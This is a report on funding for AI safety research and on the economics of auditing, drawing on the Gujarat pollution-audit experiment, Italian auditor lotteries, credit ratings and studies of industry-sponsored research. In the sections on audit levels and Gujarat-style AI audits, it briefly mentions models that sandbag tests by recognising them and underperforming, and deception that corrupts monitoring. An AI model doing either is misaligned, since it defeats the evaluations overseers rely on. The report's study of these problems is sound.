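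Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge feared that the government could dismantle them if political support weakened. The extra £120 million in October suggests that the danger has passed for now, though there is no evidence that the campaign was responsible. The grant was meant to influence public spending, which is more political than paying for tests.

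Congress could make private support for CAISI routine by passing the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation through which philanthropies and companies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. IFP favours this but thinks taxpayers should still pay for the core work. If AI companies contributed, CAISI would face a mild form of the auditee-pays problem.

### Setting the totals beside company revenue

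These sums are tiny compared with the AI industry's. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in as much in less than six days as Coefficient's planned giving for all of 2026.

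Such ratios leave out the safety work inside companies, though advocates often use them to argue that society neglects safety. A developer that employed 300 safety researchers, at $1 million a year each in pay and computing, would spend $300 million a year on safety. That is nearly as much as Coefficient's published commitments for 2025, and none of it would appear in the philanthropic totals. Companies rarely publish how many safety researchers they employ, and they would have trouble agreeing on whom to count, since some safety work also improves the product.

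Totals for public funding also depend on what counts as AI safety research. The British package of October 2026 included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government announced it under the heading of AI security. Counting it as AI safety research gives a much higher total for Britain than counting only research on the models themselves.

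The company figures do not measure spending on more capable models either. Revenue is what customers pay, much of a developer's computing power serves those customers, and its commitments are spread over many years. Coefficient's $1 billion is about 0.003% of American GDP, far below the averages in Jones's simulations, but his budget covers much more than research. Research also does not need to grow in proportion to the industry, because a good test for manipulation costs about the same to design whether the company that uses it earns $1 billion or $100 billion.

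The comparison shows that outside groups cannot match AI developers' pay or train models of the same size, and a few hundred million dollars more would not change that.

### Is money the limit?

Coefficient says staff time, not money, is the main obstacle to increasing its impact, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct over $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

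This is compatible with Barnes's complaint that fundraising limits METR's hiring. A researcher whose proposal is awaiting review is short of money, even if the funder has plenty. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other job offers when Coefficient gave them seed money to start an organisation. According to grantmaker Catherine Brewer, the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower.

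Some evidence suggests that the shortage of grantmakers is real. In 2026 Coefficient simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides its main investigator. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. But its grants were also much larger, and giving $160 million to one organisation takes far less staff time than giving $1 million to each of 160. A shortage of grantmakers therefore favours large organisations that funders already know. An unknown researcher with a modest idea may struggle to get anyone to read the proposal.

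Both sources also have an interest in the claim, because Coefficient is hiring and 80,000 Hours is encouraging people to apply. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. More staff would not help applicants whose good proposals Coefficient has already read and rejected. Either a lack of money or Coefficient's priorities kept them from being funded, and another funder could support them.

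The main constraint differs by recipient. CAISI's budget is below even the minimal estimate of what its tasks cost. Large nonprofits that Coefficient likes are probably limited more by hiring than by funding. Small or unfashionable projects struggle to find a funder with time to assess them and reasons to say yes. A new donor that hired its own assessors would help those projects more than one that gave the same amount to Coefficient.

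### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient is by far the largest grantmaker in AI safety, and it is Resolution's only funder so far. A large funder can move fast. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and it approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute within 12 days.

Good Ventures has already withdrawn from some of the causes that Coefficient used to support. If it also withdrew from part of AI safety, many organisations would lose most of their income at once, and no other funder could replace it quickly. FAR.AI is better protected because it has at least five funders, including the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports. Resolution hopes to attract other funders once it has results.

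A dominant funder can also narrow what people study without giving orders. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that applicants flatter them and may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding. One said it was hard to believe praise from people who wanted money. If most of a field's income depends on the judgement of a few dozen people, researchers have a reason to choose questions that interest those people and to keep quiet when they think the funder is wrong.

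Coefficient's grantees do not depend on it in the way that contractors depend on a company. Coefficient does not sell AI models, and the extra $52 million for Resolution depends on hiring and computing needs, so Resolution has no financial reason to reach a particular result. Grantees instead face pressure when a grant is up for renewal. More philanthropy may not spread the risk. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on the stock market value of the companies under scrutiny.

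### What public money could add, and what it could cost

Government funding could reduce the dependence on Coefficient and may bring stability. Britain's institute has a budget plan that runs to 2030, while Coefficient's grants to Redwood and Epoch AI last two or three years. But DSIT treats its figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money away from disappointing programmes. CAISI's budget has also been stable, but this has been less helpful because it stayed at $10 million while the models it tests became far more capable.

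Public funding also has more legitimacy, because voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike but have no say over a foundation's. This matters most when research supports regulation, since companies can dismiss research funded by a donor with known views on AI risk more easily than research funded by a public body.

Computing power may be the most useful thing governments can offer. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computers, data and tools. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write it into law. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies. A shared facility would mean that each university did not have to raise money for its own chips, but it would not give anyone access to a developer's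 unreleased models.

Safety researchers waiting for federal grants face a slow process and a shrinking budget. The American fiscal year began in October 2026, but in early December Congress was still negotiating that year's science budgets. The stopgap funding expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

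Political control is more serious, because it can affect what the public learns. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His letter does not prove that anyone gave the order. But an executive order earlier that month had created a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

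Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But a government could use the same power to hide findings that embarrass it or a company it favours, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing. A government can reduce this risk by giving grants to independent researchers who control their own publications. Officials could still refuse to renew a critic's grant, but they could not stop her from publishing what she had already found. Britain makes some grants of this kind through the Alignment Project, which has awarded its first 60 from a £27 million pool of public and private money, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

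## Experiments on who chooses and pays an auditor

Grants pay for much of the independent research on AI safety, but in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. It is hard to tell whether this arrangement distorts the results, because outsiders seldom know what a different auditor would have reported. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team could remeasure emissions from the same chimneys.

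### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors probably never took the samples.

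Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under the rule, most of them textile plants. They assigned 233 at random to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

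- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the firm it got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

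To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's, then divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. This let them average across pollutants. An auditor who matched the colleges exactly scored zero. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some control factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

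### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the factories over the limit and only 19% in that range. If factories had been aiming to just meet the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, so the auditors must have invented many of the numbers.

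Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported that 84.5% of readings were within the limits, while the colleges found that 55.7% were. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference, 29% of all readings, as false reports of compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some cheating remained, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

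The auditors may not have caused the whole gap, because they arranged their visits in advance and a factory could switch on its filters for the day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. But factories under the new system also had advance notice, and the gap for them was only about 5 percentage points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not depend on finding more honest ones.

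### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, reports the reduction as 28%.

The result on pollution is less solid than the one on false reports. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could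 also be due to chance.

The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a factory polluting at up to one and a half times a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Factories far over the limit therefore had a lot to lose from an honest audit, while those slightly over had little reason to change.

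Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every factory in the new system received the whole package, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. The parts also support one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

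Two results give hints about the separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at control factories after the colleges had visited one of their clients, so fear of checks probably mattered too.

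Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015, though neither J-PAL nor 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the experiment, lists the accuracy bonus among the permanent rules. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie. The factory still pays, but software draws the auditor at random and the price is fixed, so the factory cannot choose its auditor or bargain over the fee. For AI, this means that an audit can be independent even if the company pays for it.

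3ie thinks the reform succeeded partly because everyone involved already agreed that the old system had failed, and because the regulator helped run the study. The experiment cannot show how long the benefits last. Duflo and colleagues note that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Drawing auditors by lot in Italy

A reform in Italy changed who chose auditors but not the rules on their pay, so it helps to isolate the effect of choice. Professional accountants must audit every Italian town's budget, and mayors used to control their appointment. In 2011, during a debt crisis, the national government ordered towns to take auditors by random draw from a public list. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could therefore compare towns that had switched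 with towns that had not yet switched.

Towns with randomly drawn auditors raised their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this by collecting more tax. Property tax revenue rose by over 20% without an increase in rates, apparently because towns pursued owners who had been avoiding the tax.

Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. All three figures fell to about 1%. The reform had larger effects where the last hand-picked auditor was still in a first term, and so had a reason to please the mayor. The hope of future work may therefore bias an auditor even when the fee for the current job is fixed.

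Italian auditors advise towns as well as checking their accounts. They carry out more than 200 tasks a year, many of which need judgement, so in that respect their job is closer to an AI audit than measuring dust is. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances and had no second audit to check whether the reports became more accurate. Italy also had over 150,000 accountants qualified for the work. Vannutelli finds larger effects with more expert auditors in a newer version of the study, so a draw that ignored expertise could lose some of the benefit.

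The reform also proved politically fragile. In 2019 large towns persuaded the government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

### When the auditee's money does less harm

Credit ratings show a much smaller bias. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. At first Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

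Ratings rose by only about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only where expected fees were higher or credit quality was lower, which Jiang and colleagues used as measures of a greater conflict of interest.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same change and finds that ratings paid for by issuers predicted defaults more accurately and promptly than those paid for by investors. It attributes this to companies sharing more private information with an agency they have hired. Predicting defaults is a better test of quality than the level of the ratings, so this finding seriously challenges the claim that taking the auditee's money always corrupts an auditor. Agencies could still be doing both, learning more from their clients and rating them a little more generously.

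A company may show more to an auditor it has picked and trusts than to a stranger, which matters for AI because outside researchers have so little access. However, AI catastrophes are rare, so an auditor could be too lenient for years without anyone finding out. Defaults, by contrast, happen often enough to embarrass a credit rating agency that rates its clients too generously.

Carbon offsets are a more worrying comparison. An offset project sells credits for emissions it claims to prevent and hires an auditor to confirm the amount. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes research by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles on 95 projects that earlier studies had found to overstate their benefits. Of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest credit registry, 64% had validated at least one of these projects, so the problem extended beyond a few bad firms.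 But the study began with known failures and had no comparison group of auditors paid another way, so it does not show that the payment system caused those failures.

Carbon credits depend on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, which no instrument can measure. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles said she had counted over 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit. Verra disputes the conclusions of the study covered in that article. Giles also said that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit from more credits. If she is right, changing who pays the auditor would not help unless the new payer wanted a different answer.

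### What carries over to AI

Some questions in an AI audit have definite answers, and others are more like the carbon estimates. The first kind includes whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether the scores can be reproduced, and whether customers are using the model that the auditor tested. The Gujarat results should apply fairly well to these questions, because a second team could catch a false answer.

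They apply less well to the questions that worry people most, such as whether a model will escape human control, where there is no meter and no legal limit. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, a third test may not settle the question. An auditor could also favour a client without inventing data, for instance by ending the tests early or describing an odd result as "inconclusive". This kind of bias would be harder to detect with repeat checks.

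The shortage of auditors is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. These groups specialise, so a draw to select a biological weapons expert might have only one or two candidates. By comparison, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the first year of the Gujarat experiment.

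There are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose much of its future work. Changing who pays would only partly solve this, because even METR depends on the companies for access.

### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. For example, a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

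| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without safeguards, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
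| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust what the company says. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of its internal tests, read records of its decisions and ask staff whether practice matches policy. At AAL-3, they watch major training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to cheat. According to the proposal, audits at this level could one day be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

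Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because a check of one product can mislead. A public chatbot might pass every test while the company's engineers use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. A company could also protect its product well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and possibly AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment in the necessary tools began soon. The proposal acknowledges that the cost estimates are loose.

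The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. The fee should not depend on the result, and audit firms should not rely too heavily on one client. Other industries often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but AI may need a higher one because it has so few potential clients. From AAL-2, the rules also include waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. At AAL-3, funding for the audit must come from someone other than the audited company.

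At AAL-1 and AAL-2, a company could still choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's old system also had certification and limits on repeat work, and auditors could be struck off, but they still invented readings. The AI proposal adds a body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. This body would matter more than the disclosure rules, because the Gujarat regulator rarely checked whether audits were accurate.

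### Other ways to pay

An appendix to the proposal lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay. Insurers or business customers in high-risk industries could pay, a regulator could run a central fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy to an industry body or an independent one. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these, because there is so little evidence on how well they work, but they call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Until someone settles the question, nobody can carry out an AAL-3 audit under the proposal's rules.

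The appendix favours a closer look at insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. But its losses stop at the policy's limit, so it has little reason to pay for research into disasters whose damage would far exceed that limit. According to the proposal itself, insurance will probably work best for the everyday risks of using AI. Business customers' incentives are similarly limited, since they care most about errors that would hurt their own operations.

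A fund run by a regulator is closest to the Gujarat system and could cover the largest risks. But it would also give the government power over which audits take place, a concern given the reported limits on what CAISI may publish. An independent body funded by a levy would reduce that danger, provided the industry did not control its board.

The levy could be very small. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue, recently running at about $68 billion a year, would raise $6.8 million annually from that company alone, probably enough for an AAL-3 audit of it. Recruiting the auditors would be harder than raising the money.

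### What a Gujarat-style AI audit would need

An accreditation body would assign auditors at random by keeping a list of approved teams for each kind of risk and drawing one for each company. It would first need to find enough qualified people without a stake in the company and clear them in advance to see trade secrets. A contract or an audit law would also have to require companies to accept the auditor drawn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client. A three-year term without renewal, as in Italy, would give auditors that time and remove the temptation to please the company. Where only one team has the right skills, a government institute might have to do the audit.

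A central pool with flat pay would give auditors a fixed fee for each assurance level, plus a budget for computing. Gujarat's auditors had a set list of pollutants to measure, but an AI audit has no natural end, so a flat fee would reward a team for stopping early. The pool's managers would therefore need an agreed minimum amount of work for each level, and auditors would need a way to request more money when they found something alarming.

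For the repeat measurements, a second team could test the same model with the same access. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the model, its settings and its safeguards, because developers change their systems often. If there were only ten audits each year, repeating 20% of them would mean two repeats, too few to judge most auditors. Repeating a random fifth of the tests within every audit would be better. The second team should also do some of its work through ordinary customer accounts, without warning, in case the company had prepared a special version for the auditors. Even that may not be enough if the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

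Pay for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, accuracy was judged against the colleges' readings. An AI auditor whose bonus depended on agreeing with a second team would lose money for finding a danger that the other team had missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a trusted body could plant known flaws in copies of a model and reward the auditors who found them. This would require the developer's help and realistic flaws, and auditors might become good at finding only the kinds of flaws that people plant.

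Someone would also have to act on the findings. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories most at risk of this were the ones that cleaned up. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing AI rules generally require companies to have safety policies but set few requirements for what the policies must contain. An auditor can then confirm that a company followed its own policy, even if the policy is weak.

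A small trial could begin before any of these institutions exist. A philanthropic funder could pay two teams, one chosen by the developer and one drawn at random, to check the same claims about the same model with equal access. Repeating this across several models would show how often the developer's chosen team wrote the more favorable report. The trial would need only a few willing developers.

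## Comparisons of industry-funded and independently funded research

Auditors check claims that a company has already made, whereas researchers also decide what to study, what to compare it with and whether to publish. A sponsor could influence any of those decisions. Medicine has the best evidence on how far sponsors do so. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and that many trials are similar enough to compare.

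### Drug and device trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by makers of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers included more than 8,000 trials. The review's main results are ratios, where 1 means that industry-sponsored and other studies were equally likely to have a given feature.

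| Feature | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Result on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

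If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to show a difference. The fourth row suggests that sponsored studies more often put a favourable "spin" on their own data.

Cochrane found no difference between industry-funded and independently funded studies in how well they assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or reported the outcomes they had planned to report. The industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. Careless methods therefore don't seem to explain the bias, and someone who graded each study with the usual checklist would miss it.

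Part of the gap may reflect which drugs companies choose to test, rather than bias. A company learns a lot about a drug before paying for a large trial and can drop the ones that look weak, so its trials would succeed more often even if it ran them perfectly. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

Some smaller reviews find no clear effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers hand surgery, found positive main outcomes in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio of these figures, 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's, so the review may have had too few trials to detect the effect.

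### How a sponsor can influence honest research

A sponsor can influence the evidence by choosing which questions to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if each project is accurate, together they direct attention away from the sponsors' products.

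The choice of comparison also matters, because a drug looks better against a placebo than against its strongest competitor. According to the same article, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, a different dose, or another drug from the same company.

Sponsors can also withhold results. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review, found that drug companies' studies were less likely to be published than other studies. It also found that their odds of favouring the sponsor were about four times as high, and attributed this to unsuitable comparisons and unpublished studies. Suppose a company runs ten sound trials and five succeed. If it publishes all five successes and only one failure, readers will see a success rate of 83% instead of 50%.

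Quality checklists miss these problems because they cover how well researchers carried out a published study, not whether they asked the right question or left other studies unpublished. AI companies' research could have the same problems. A developer could study how criminals misuse its model but not whether ordinary users become dependent on it, compare a new model only with its own previous model, or omit an unfavorable test result from its report.

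### Funding and citations in AI research

AI safety research has far fewer than 8,000 comparable trials, and the closest equivalent is in medical AI. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed 639 papers on 173 commercial products that analyse medical scans. Researchers independent of the seller wrote 49% of the papers in an earlier review and 45% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Antonissen and colleagues did not check whether the independent papers were less favourable, although their data would be a good starting point for doing so.

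Early work on AI funding relied on historical comparison. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology companies fund academics for some of the same reasons that tobacco companies did, including to look socially responsible and influence which questions researchers ask. However, similar tactics do not prove that the funding has the same effects, and tobacco companies were defending a product whose harms were much better established.

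More recent studies count papers by funding source. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for funders in the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers.

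Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 28% had at least one author from industry, and the share was more than a third for papers from 2024. Their figure is higher partly because it includes university projects that a company researcher joined, even if the company didn't fund them. Only 2.7% of the papers came entirely from industry.

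Industry-funded papers attract more attention, with a median of 86 citations in Gnewuch and Ruas's data, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. But citations partly measure usefulness. One of the most cited company papers introduced PyTorch, a free software library from Meta that many AI researchers use.

Two of the study's more striking claims are weaker than they look. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, so an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The study also calls industry-funded research insular because it cites other industry-funded research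 about 2% more than average, but on the same measure, the other two groups showed an even stronger preference for citing research from their own group.

### Undisclosed ties

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of ties between technology companies and academics. The researchers took 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. The search covered the period set by each journal's disclosure rules, which was three to five years.

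They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Just 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration.

The 49% figure includes some weak connections. For example, a paper about Twitter with ten authors counted if one of them had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee. But public records are incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in public records. They also estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie, but this is less certain because they knew the reviewers' names for only 49 papers.

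AI research has similar gaps in disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 signatories of an article on AI regulation, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Ties to AI companies are now common in philosophy, and *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) calls on the field's journals to require disclosure.

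Disclosing funding sources takes little effort and lets readers judge published studies for themselves. But even complete disclosure in every paper would not reveal missing studies, such as projects that a company had declined to fund.

### What companies study

Company and university research cover different topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. The sample contained 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, and an AI model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The study credited each institution on a shared paper in proportion to its number of authors.

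Company safety research concentrated on testing and alignment, which mostly take place before a model's release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords about risks in real use, such as medical errors and misinformation. About 4% of all company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks.

Dividing their counts for some of the topics by each group's total number of papers gives a more mixed picture:

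| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Made-up facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but they wrote about made-up facts and coding errors twice as often as universities did. This fits the idea that commercial incentives direct research, including toward some real problems, because such errors annoy paying customers. Safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' papers, compared with 12% of universities'. The counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

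Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a comparable pattern for social media. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves shape what spreads. One would expect this if companies preferred to blame their users for the problem. But in research on mental health, which could also be very damaging for the companies, ties were about as common as average.

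### What companies report about their own models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside new models with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The study scored each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and its context) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and energy use. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

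The method exaggerates this gap. A developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out, whereas an outside study of bias was included in the sample because it was about bias. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not whether the findings are correct. Commercial motives don't fully explain the sparse reporting, since universities that released their own models scored only 0.2 points higher than companies.

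Changes over time are more informative, because developers' earlier reports show what they were able to disclose. Reports on models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs, but those from the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Meta published detailed results on bias for several early models and only vague statements for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

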